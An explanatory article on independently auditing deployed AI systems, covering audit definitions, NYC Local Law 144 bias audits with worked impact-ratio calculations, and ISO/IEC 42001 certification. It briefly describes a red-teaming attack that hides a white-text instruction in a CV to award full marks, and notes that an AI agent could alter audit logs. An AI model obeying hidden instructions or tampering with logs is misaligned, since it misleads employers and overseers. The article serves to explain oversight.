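# What an independent audit of a deployed AI system covers: risk assessment, quality management and compliance checks

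## What counts as an independent audit of an AI system

In an independent audit of an AI system, an outside party examines a system in use and the organisation responsible for it. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with criteria set beforehand, and reports how far the system or the organisation meets them. Auditing is much older than AI. Accountants audit company accounts, and aviation regulators require audits of how the parts of an aircraft work together. As software began to rank job applicants and read medical scans, governments started to ask for similar audits. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, recommends mandatory audits for designated high-risk AI systems wherever regulators have the authority to require them.

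People use the word "audit" for very different activities. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, started from 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept the 58 that considered the system around the model as well as the model itself. Fewer than half of the 58 used the word "auditor", and the full set covered 33 different qualities, from technical performance to trust. Policy writers use their terms almost as loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a model or system.

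### The four parts of an audit

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard on quality management for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act, defines an audit as a "systematic and independent process" for obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far it meets the audit criteria. CEN and CENELEC, which are European standards bodies, took this definition from the common vocabulary of international management standards. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has almost the same wording. The finished European standard, EN 18286:2026, followed in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it became applicable on 14 October 2026 as a harmonised standard, so a company that follows it is presumed to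 comply with the parts of the law the standard covers.

The definition has four parts: an object, criteria, evidence and an independent judge.

The object of an audit is whatever the requirements apply to. CEN-CENELEC allows almost anything, including a product, a process, a design, a set of data, a claim, a person or an organisation. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) read the proposed AI Act as a plan for a European auditing system, although the Act does not call it that. They likewise hold that an auditor can examine a person, an organisational unit or a technical system, and that these audits complement one another. Most of the disagreement about AI audits concerns this part of the definition.

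Audit criteria are the requirements against which the auditor judges the evidence. They can come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or the organisation's own policies, and ISO lets an auditor combine them. They have to be specific enough for the auditor to tell when they haven't been met. "The tool should treat applicants fairly" is hard to check, but an auditor can check "a recruiter reads every CV before a rejection goes out". When NTIA asked for public comments, respondents disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on criteria. There is still little agreement in the research literature, where fewer than 5% of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed refer to an established standard or certification.

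Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. An auditor gathers it by observing, measuring, testing, reading documents and talking to people, and normally works from samples because time and budget are limited. The evidence an auditor can gather also depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal parameters, and "outside-the-box" access adds context such as the training data. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) treats black-box access as the bare minimum and argues that the right level depends on the question the audit is meant to answer.

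An auditor must be independent, which ISO defines as acting without bias or conflict of interest and, wherever practicable, having no part in the activity being audited. Professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no question of money and relationships. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) criticises this approach and argues for degrees of independence instead. Whether a fee from the audited company impairs an auditor's judgement is a separate dispute.

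### First-, second- and third-party audits

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone else with an interest in the organisation examines it, as when a hospital inspects a software supplier before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, a body that neither belongs to the organisation nor buys from it, such as a certification company or a regulator, conducts the examination.

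An internal audit is still internal when an outside firm carries it out on the organisation's behalf, so a consultancy that a vendor hires to run its internal audit is doing first-party work. In the strict sense, "independent audit" means a third-party audit. Much published AI auditing does not meet that definition. Davis and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the audits they reviewed took an internal approach. Diakopoulos suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better word than "audit" when a product team checks its own product.

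### Model and system, provider and deployer

The draft standard illustrates a machine learning model with the equation *y* = 3 + 7*x*, where the numbers 3 and 7 were learned from data and *y* is the prediction for a given *x*. A large language model has billions of such numbers. Both are mathematical constructs that turn inputs into outputs, and neither rejects anyone on its own.

The system is the model together with its software, data, users and procedures, as deployed. Writers on auditing do not always distinguish the system from the model. Davis and colleagues discuss one study that is presented as an audit of systems for classifying melanoma but measures only the models, using figures such as sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model detects). Their review also identifies three places where a model connects to something larger. First, components of one system interact, as when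 a hospital's patient records pass into a diagnostic model and may lose their formatting. Second, a whole system interacts with its surroundings, as when physicians use its recommendations to help decide whom to treat first. Third, one AI system feeds another, as when a commercial language model summarises patient records and a separate program predicts risk from the summaries.

EU law divides responsibility along similar lines. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses the system in its work. A company that builds a tool for its own staff is both, and a deployer can become a provider in some circumstances. Davis and colleagues note that the AI Act does not make clear how far a company may modify someone else's general-purpose model before it takes on legal obligations of its own.

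### An invented example: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a retail chain receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys a CV-screening tool from a software vendor. The vendor built the tool on a language model it rents from another company. The tool reads each CV alongside the job advertisement, scores the CV from 0 to 100 and writes a short reason for the score. Recruiters see the applicants in order of score, and in busy weeks they seldom get past the first page.

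Under the AI Act, the vendor is the system's provider and the retailer is its deployer. The company that trained the language model is the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task and that other firms build into their products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists hiring as a key example of high-risk AI, the category with the Act's strictest product requirements. Not all of those requirements apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the obligations for high-risk systems.

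An auditor who came to look at the tool could ask for any of the following. No single company holds all of it.

- The decisions: the scores, and which applicants the recruiters then invited or turned down. The retailer has these.
- The risk file, in which the vendor records the harms it foresaw, how likely and how severe it judged them to be, and what it did about them.
- The data. The vendor has the CVs on which it tested the tool; the training data of the language model sits with the company that trained it, and the vendor has probably never seen them.
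- Procedures, such as who at the vendor approves a new version and who at the retailer decides how low a score still earns a reading, and whether staff follow them in practice.
- Human oversight: whether a recruiter can overrule a score, and how often anyone does. Researchers have examined the same thing in child protection, where they compared social workers' own risk scores with those of a decision-support algorithm.
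- Logs of inputs, outputs and software versions. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cautions that an AI agent, its provider or its host could alter the logs that an auditor relies on.
- Supplier contracts, including what the model company must tell the vendor before it changes or withdraws the model. This is a practical worry. The Argentine financial start-up Belo lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts, and its only recourse was an online form.
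- Incidents: malfunctions, complaints from applicants, and what the companies did in response.

Several of these items match what the AI Act calls essential requirements, which are results a high-risk system must achieve by any technical means its provider chooses. CEN-CENELEC lists these requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The draft covers suppliers and serious incidents separately, under the provider's quality management.

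### What the auditor delivers

ISO defines an audit finding as the result of comparing evidence with the audit criteria, and the audit conclusion as the auditor's overall judgement based on all the findings. A finding that the organisation or product fails a requirement is a nonconformity. If the requirement is legal, auditors usually call the failure non-compliance.

A list of nonconformities is the most useful product for the audited company, since each entry identifies something it has to fix. Outsiders more often see an opinion, in which the auditor states an overall conclusion and how much confidence it deserves. Financial auditors distinguish "reasonable" assurance from weaker "limited" assurance, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for the companies that train the most capable models. A certificate states only that an organisation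 or product met a particular standard on a given date. It is easy to use in a purchasing decision but gives readers very little basis for questioning the result.

Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to set out the scope of the audit, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which those conclusions hold, and recommendations. They would give the full report to the company's board and release a redacted version to outsiders. Audit reports are not always published. Under the proposal for the AI Act that Mökander and colleagues analysed, a notified body (an organisation that an EU state designates to assess products) periodically audits the provider's quality management and gives the report to the provider.

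Researchers' audits tend to produce numerical metrics. In the review by Davis and colleagues, 53.4% of the documents did so, while 34.5% gave a pass-or-fail or similar categorical result, 19.0% an audit summary or report, and 3.4% a standard or certification. Much of what is called auditing therefore ends in a score, as do most tests of AI models.

### How an audit differs from a test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually on set tasks with scores. The vendor in the invented case might give the language model a thousand CVs with known contents and count how often it extracts the dates of employment correctly. In red-teaming, people or programs look for failures by trying to make a model or system misbehave. A red-teamer might hide an instruction to award full marks in a CV, using white text that a recruiter would not see.

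Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true. They use "assessment" to cover both, and define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based assessment by a qualified party that gives other people assurance about a claim or a standard. An auditor can therefore use the results of evaluations and red-teaming as evidence, though people dispute whether such tests could replace an audit.

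| | Capability evaluation | Red-teaming | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What can the model do, and how well? | How can someone make the model or system misbehave? | How far does the object meet the stated criteria? |
| Object | Usually a model | A model or a system | A system, a product, an organisation or a claim |
| Criteria | A scoring rule, often without a pass mark | Kinds of misbehaviour to look for, often open-ended | A law, standard, policy or claim, stated beforehand |
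| Evidence | Scored answers to set tasks | Records of attempts and of the failures they caused | Records, interviews, observation and tests, including evaluations and red-teaming |
| Who acts on the result | Developers, and customers choosing a model | Engineers who repair the weaknesses | The audited organisation, its customers, regulators and the public |

The bottom row matters because an auditor usually has no power to withdraw a product or compensate anyone. Diakopoulos points out that an audit produces information, and that accountability follows only if regulators, courts or citizens' groups understand and use it.

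### Four views of what to examine

An audit can examine almost anything, so someone has to choose its object, and published classifications do not settle the choice. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) divides audits into technical, legal and ethical ones according to the baseline, and adds that a single audit can be all three. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) sorts them by target, including the reliability of the service, how people work with it, compliance, and large-scale effects on society. There are four main positions on what an auditor should look at first.

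Researchers, journalists and civil-society groups concerned with algorithmic accountability want the auditor to examine the decisions a system produces and their effects on people. Bodies that write management standards, and the firms that certify companies against them, want the auditor to examine an organisation's policies, its division of responsibility and whether its staff follow its procedures. European legislators, and the standards committees that work for them, treat an AI system as a product and ask whether it conforms to the law. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to verify a frontier developer's claims about safety and security, using confidential information, and to judge its practices against relevant standards.

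For the CV-screening tool, whom the auditor visits depends on what is being audited. An auditor of outcomes would start at the retailer, with the scores and the rejections. An auditor of management systems could go to any of the three companies, and an auditor of legal conformity would ask the vendor for its technical documentation. An auditor checking safety claims about the language model would go to the company that trained it, which probably doesn't know of the retailer.

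## The case for auditing outcomes: statistical tests of a system's decisions

If the CV-screening tool ranks a good applicant too low, that person loses the chance of a job, even if the vendor kept good records. People who favour auditing outcomes argue that an auditor should count the decisions and see who gets the bad ones, because the decisions are what harm people. For the retailer, this means taking a year of applications, sorting them by sex and ethnic group, and calculating the share of each group that reached a recruiter.

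Counting has practical advantages too. The auditor doesn't need to see inside the language model. The count reflects everything that affected the result, including the retailer's choice of cut-off score, which testing the model alone would not reveal. It also detects unintended discrimination, which US employment law calls disparate impact and for which an employer can be liable. A vendor with a complete risk file and conscientious staff could still sell a tool that selects women from one ethnic group at half the rate of men, and an auditor who read only the file would probably not find out.

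### Outside audits of bias

Researchers were auditing outcomes well before any law required it. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classify a person's gender from a photograph. Without access to the code, they ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through each program and counted the mistakes. Each program classified most faces correctly, but error rates differed widely between groups. The highest error rate for any program was 0.8% on lighter-skinned men and 34.7% on darker-skinned women. Comparing only men with women, or only lighter with darker skin, would have shown a smaller gap.

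*Actionable Auditing* (2019), Buolamwini's follow-up with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, found that all three companies had released new versions that made fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of about 31% and 22.5% for the same group. Publicity seems to have led the companies named in the first audit to improve their programs, and to have had much less effect on their competitors.

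Other outside auditors set up automated accounts that imitate users, or ask real users to donate their data. Diakopoulos considers donated data the stronger evidence about systems such as social media feeds, because it records what real people saw. Neither method helps much with hiring. Anyone can pay to test a face-classification service, but only the retailer and its vendor can see whom the CV tool rejected, so an outside auditor needs a law that makes employers open their records.

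### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024). The city council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* in November of that year, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023, after the city had written detailed rules. Under the law, employers may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year.

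The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by people or drawn from other evidence. The job must also have a link to an office in the city. Suppose the retail chain hires there. Its recruiters seldom look beyond the top of the ranking, so the score probably counts for more than anything else. The retailer could still argue that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters weigh the whole CV.

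The employer must ensure that an audit is done. A vendor may commission one and share it with customers, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide to the law it enforces. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. Auditors are not independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a material financial interest in either company.

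Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records from employers' use of the tool on real applicants. Several employers can pool their records, and an employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead but must explain where it came from. The agency has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data. It forbids auditors to guess an applicant's race or sex, for instance by using software to infer it.

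The calculation itself is simple. For a tool that selects people, the auditor works out two figures for each group:

- selection rate = number who move forward ÷ number who applied
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If 40 of 100 Hispanic women get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. When a tool only gives scores, the auditor instead uses each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The scoring rate is a rough substitute. If the retailer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, women could be as likely as men to score above the median and still get almost none of the interviews.

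The auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, using the categories in which US employers report their workforce to the federal government. There are seven racial and ethnic categories, so the combined table has fourteen rows. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a category with less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the category's number of applicants and their rate. The auditor also states how many people were left out of the calculation because their sex or ethnicity is unknown.

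The employer then posts a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, all the rates and ratios, and the date it began using the tool. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500 each. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

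### No pass mark, and the four-fifths rule

An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The agency's guide states that the law does not require any specific action based on an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Most people who read the published audits look for 0.8. The figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that the four-fifths rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace civil rights law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may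 be able to justify a practice that produces a ratio below 0.8, and may still be discriminating if the ratio is higher. In most of the interviews by Groves and colleagues, auditors called the rule a flawed target that they had to address because their clients cared about it.

### A worked calculation

Suppose the retailer sets a cut-off score, and only applicants above it reach a recruiter. Over a year, 1,800 applicants state their sex and belong to one of two ethnic groups, A and B.

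| Applicants | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 200 | 25.0% | 0.83 |
| Group A | 1,300 | 372 | 28.6% | 1.00 |
| Group B | 500 | 128 | 25.6% | 0.89 |
| Men in A | 700 | 204 | 29.1% | 0.91 |
| Men in B | 300 | 96 | 32.0% | 1.00 |
| Women in A | 600 | 168 | 28.0% | 0.88 |
| Women in B | 200 | 32 | 16.0% | 0.50 |

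The tool clears 0.8 in the comparisons by sex alone and by ethnic group alone, but women in B advance at half the rate of men in B. The simpler comparisons hide this gap because men in B advance at the highest rate, which raises the average for group B, while the 600 women in A raise the average for women. This is why the city requires the combined table. Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern in facial analysis systems.

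Some of the gap behind the 0.50 ratio could be luck, since even a tool with no bias would give somewhat different rates in two groups of a few hundred people. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is √(1/32 − 1/200 + 1/96 − 1/300), or about 0.18. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.72. The whole interval lies below 0.8, so chance is a poor explanation. With a quarter as many applicants (8 of 50 women against 24 of 75 men), the ratio would still be 0.50, but the interval would run from 0.24 to 1.02, and the auditor couldn't rule out equal treatment. For the comparison by sex, the same method gives an interval of 0.72 to 0.97, so the true ratio could be below 0.8 even though the measured ratio is 0.83.

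The city's rules don't require such intervals, but its examples show why they would help. In one, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women get a ratio of 0.67. If one more of them had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00. In another example, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, who make up so little of the data that the auditor could leave their ratio out.

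An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the older practice was to choose the groups to compare before looking at the data, whereas the city's method compares every group with whichever one has the highest rate. With fourteen groups, the highest and lowest rates will often differ noticeably by chance alone. The interval of 0.35 to 0.72 was calculated as if the auditor had planned from the start to compare women in B with men in B, so it somewhat understates the uncertainty.

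### How the law has worked

Very few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures are a better guide to professional jobs than to work in shops or warehouses.

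The 95% of these employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. An employer without one may use no automated tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have had an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others should have. When the team contacted employers to check its results, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One company had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in the city.

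Interviews that Groves and colleagues held with 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024 suggest that some companies deliberately withhold their audits. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the results. One plausible motive is to avoid discrimination claims. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much larger claim.

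The auditors also had trouble getting data. Vendors held much of it and worried about releasing it, and non-disclosure agreements made access harder. Some clients collected no data on ethnicity or gender and believed that this made bias impossible. One client had no record of its applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the national population is split that way. Auditors reported that others in the business inferred race and gender from names, despite the city's ban on doing so. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave excellent results.

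Some of the auditors' experiences were better. Some clients who had shared little data gave full access once the first results showed a problem, and one auditor thought the audits had at least made companies write down what their AI systems were. Even so, most of those interviewed approved of the law's aims but thought poorly of its effect.

Gerchick and colleagues made the most complete study of the audits. Over 18 months they collected every audit they could find, a total of 116 from 44 reports that 31 organisations had posted by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and none of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone.

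That figure and the earlier study's count of only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386 measure different things. Wright and colleagues counted single ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio, and an audit with more than a dozen ratios has many chances to include one. The later study also drew on a much larger set of reports. Neither set is a fair sample of the tools in use, since employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8.

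In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an examination of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The city had relied mainly on complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and that 75% of the calls never reached the right department. That department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit, so they were presumably among the more willing to comply.

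The city did not accept that the evidence pointed to widespread non-compliance, and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. The department promised better handling of complaints, technical help with reviewing audits, and checks that employers renew them each year. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises because applicants rejected by a tool usually have no way of knowing it exists.

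States that have legislated since then have not copied New York City's audit requirement, which makes employers measure outcomes but does not prohibit discriminatory ones. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two of the new laws. Since 1 January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois to use AI in employment decisions where the effect is discriminatory, or to use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Employers must also tell workers about the AI, though the state has postponed the detailed rules on how. Illinois does not require anyone to measure whether the effect is discriminatory. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires written notices but no bias audit. A court hearing a discrimination claim there may take an employer's own anti-bias testing into account.

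### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism of Local Law 144 concerns which employers it covers. Two employers can buy the same tool from the same vendor, and only the one that admits to giving the score the most weight needs an audit. Groves and colleagues found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions, while civil-society groups had warned that employers would use the words "substantially assist" to claim they were exempt. One employer in Wright and colleagues' study published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

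Defenders of outcome audits can reply that this is a drafting fault, not a reason against measuring decisions. That seems right, though incomplete. A legislature could define the tools by what they do, and Connecticut's definition is already broader, since it covers any output that is a substantial factor in an employment decision. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all on a public website. This would make audits much easier to find and stop employers from quietly replacing old ones. The agency would still have to look for employers that had wrongly decided they were exempt.

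The data are a more serious problem, because they affect the numbers even when everyone follows the rules. Pooling data from several employers can completely hide one employer's bad result. Suppose the retailer's records on group B are pooled with those of other employers, who had 2,700 male and 1,800 female applicants from that group and advanced 32% of each. The pooled rates would be 32% for men and 30.4% for women, a ratio of 0.95. The retailer could lawfully post that ratio on its website while selecting women in B half as often as men. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted.

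Missing data can be as damaging, and 83% of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. To measure the possible effect, they assumed that all the unidentified applicants belonged to a single group, and calculated that group's rate first as if none had advanced and then as if all had. If the retailer had another 100 applicants of unknown sex and ethnicity, the rate for women in B could be between 32/300 and 132/300. The impact ratio relative to the men's 32% could then be between 0.33 and 1.38.

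Where the audits gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure rests on an extreme assumption, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. If the unidentified applicants resemble the identified ones in sex and ethnicity, the share that could have been below 0.8 falls to 28%, which is still a lot.

Test data avoid the gaps in real data but can be unrealistic. One in six of the audit reports relied on test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. A city could fix most of these problems by requiring each employer's own figures alongside the pooled ones, a range for every ratio, and test data that resemble real applicants. Small employers would still have too few applicants in many groups to support a firm conclusion.

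The most serious objection is that even an accurate impact ratio measures only one aspect of a tool's decisions. One commenter in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* argued that bias is too complex to reduce to an impact ratio, and that an auditor must also consider whether the scores are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to. A tool that scored CVs at random would tend to have ratios close to 1.00 in large groups, but it would be useless to the retailer and unfair to every good applicant it turned down.

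A low ratio can also mislead. Suppose the retailer is filling two kinds of job, and the tool passes 40% of applicants for shop work and 10% of applicants for head-office posts, men and women alike. Of the 300 men in B, 220 apply to the shops and 80 to head office, so 88 and 8 advance. Of the 200 women in B, 40 apply to the shops and 160 to head office, so 16 and 16 advance. The totals are 96 and 32, as in the table, and the ratio is again 0.50, although men and women who applied for the same kind of job had the same chance of advancing. The city allows auditors to combine different jobs, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits.

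The best reply is that a low ratio was only meant as a reason to investigate. Federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule that way, and an auditor who finds a ratio of 0.50 can then analyse each job separately, check whether high scorers turn out to be good employees, and see whether the gap remains. This is a good defence of ratios as a starting point, but Local Law 144 lets the auditor stop once the ratios are in the table. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the law leaves largely to auditors how they access the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

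The ratios miss other harms. The required categories don't include age or disability, so a ratio can't show that a blind applicant was unable to complete an online form. It also can't show whether the vendor kept CVs for too long or trained the tool on poor data, an area where EU law places duties directly on the provider. The ratios also don't cover what happens after the tool passes an applicant on, when recruiters may widen or close the gap.

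An auditor could improve the count by adding more groups and following applicants through to a job offer. But to find out why women in B do worse, the auditor would have to ask who at the retailer chose the cut-off score, what the vendor tested before releasing the tool, and whether anyone noticed the gap earlier. Those answers would have to come from the two companies' records and staff.

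## The case for auditing the organisation: quality and AI management systems

The vendor of the CV-screening tool might release a new version every month, and the company behind the language model might change the model in between. By the time an auditor has a year of applications to count, the version that scored the first ones will have been replaced. The count is still a fair record of what happened to those applicants, but the retailer will use a different version next month. People who favour auditing the organisation therefore want the auditor to check whether the vendor reliably finds and corrects faults in its tool, because the same staff and procedures will produce the next version.

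Good procedures can also catch a fault before it harms anyone. Suppose an engineer rewrites the instructions that tell the model how to treat gaps in employment, and the new wording lowers the scores of women who took time off to raise children. An auditor who counts decisions can detect this only after the tool has rejected enough of those women to show a pattern, but a vendor that tests every version for bias before release could detect it the same day. The auditor then checks that the vendor runs the test and holds back versions that fail.

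An organisation's procedures leave evidence that an auditor can examine even when a group is too small for reliable statistics. For example, if only four applicants come from a small ethnic group, their impact ratio won't be reliable, but the auditor can still ask whether the vendor considered how the tool treats them and who decided what to do about it.

One audit can also cover many products. Under CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft on quality management, a company must have common quality management documentation for all the AI systems covered, and if it finds a fault in one system, it must determine whether the others have the same fault. If the vendor also sells a tool for scheduling interviews, the CV tool's impact ratios don't apply to it, but a poor procedure for handling complaints affects both tools.

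This argument assumes that companies with good procedures build better systems, which is an empirical question. It also assumes that an auditor can tell whether a well-written procedure works in practice.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, processes and controls for AI. It is voluntary and applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so the retailer, the vendor and the model company could each seek a certificate. Its requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, follow the same outline as ISO's standards for quality and information security.

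| Clause | What the organisation must do | What an auditor might ask the CV vendor for |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out what affects its use of AI, who has an interest in it, and which activities the management system covers | The scope statement, to see whether it includes the CV tool |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy, and the name of the person who reports on it to the directors |
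| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives | The risk assessment, the impact assessment and the list of controls |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and properly managed documents | Training records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at intervals and after significant changes | The assessment that followed the last change of language model |
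| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and hold management reviews | The latest internal audit report and the minutes of the review |
| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities and deal with their causes | The log of corrective actions |

Clause 6 contains two assessments that are easy to confuse. In the AI risk assessment, the organisation identifies what could keep it from meeting its own objectives for AI, estimates the likelihood and consequences, and decides which risks to treat first. The AI system impact assessment covers how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. The vendor's risk assessment might include losing its largest customer after a discrimination claim. Its impact assessment would have to cover the applicants who lost interviews, even if none of them sued. The organisation must consider the results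 of the impact assessment in its risk assessment.

Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. The organisation first decides which controls it needs to address its risks. It then checks them against Annex A for any it has overlooked, and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and explains why it included or excluded each control in the annex. It can also add controls of its own.

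The statement of applicability gives the organisation a good deal of freedom, so an auditor should read it closely. The vendor might exclude the controls on data because it doesn't train language models. An auditor could object that the vendor tests its tool on thousands of real CVs and so has to know where they came from and whether they resemble the retailer's applicants.

### How a certification audit works

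ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certification companies do that, and national accreditation bodies check them. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for companies that certify AI management systems. It adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that audit and certify management systems. Certifiers must show that they are competent and reliable in auditing AI management in particular, since an experienced factory auditor may not know what to ask about a language model.

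LRQA, a certification company, describes each step in a note to its clients, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*. The first visit, stage 1, usually lasts two days and mainly concerns documents. At the CV vendor, the auditor would meet the senior managers and read the AI policy, the scope, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability, and the records of internal audits and management reviews. The auditor would also check that the chosen controls deal with the risks the vendor has identified. The report on this visit grades any problems by severity, so that the vendor can fix them before stage 2. LRQA confirms the second visit only after an independent technical review of the first.

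In stage 2, the auditor checks whether staff follow the documents. Suppose the vendor's procedure requires a product manager to read the results of a bias test before approving each release. The auditor could ask both the manager and the engineer who prepared the last release how it was approved, then select several releases and compare the dates of the test, the approval and the launch. The vendor must already have completed at least one internal audit and one management review, so it can't rely on newly written documents alone.

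LRQA also includes what it calls functional testing, in which auditors try out controls, committees, reporting processes and the handling of complaints. For some controls, they use representative samples based on the number of AI products on the market or the number of users. This tests the management system. An auditor can confirm, without running a bias test on the tool, that the vendor ran its own and that someone acted on the result.

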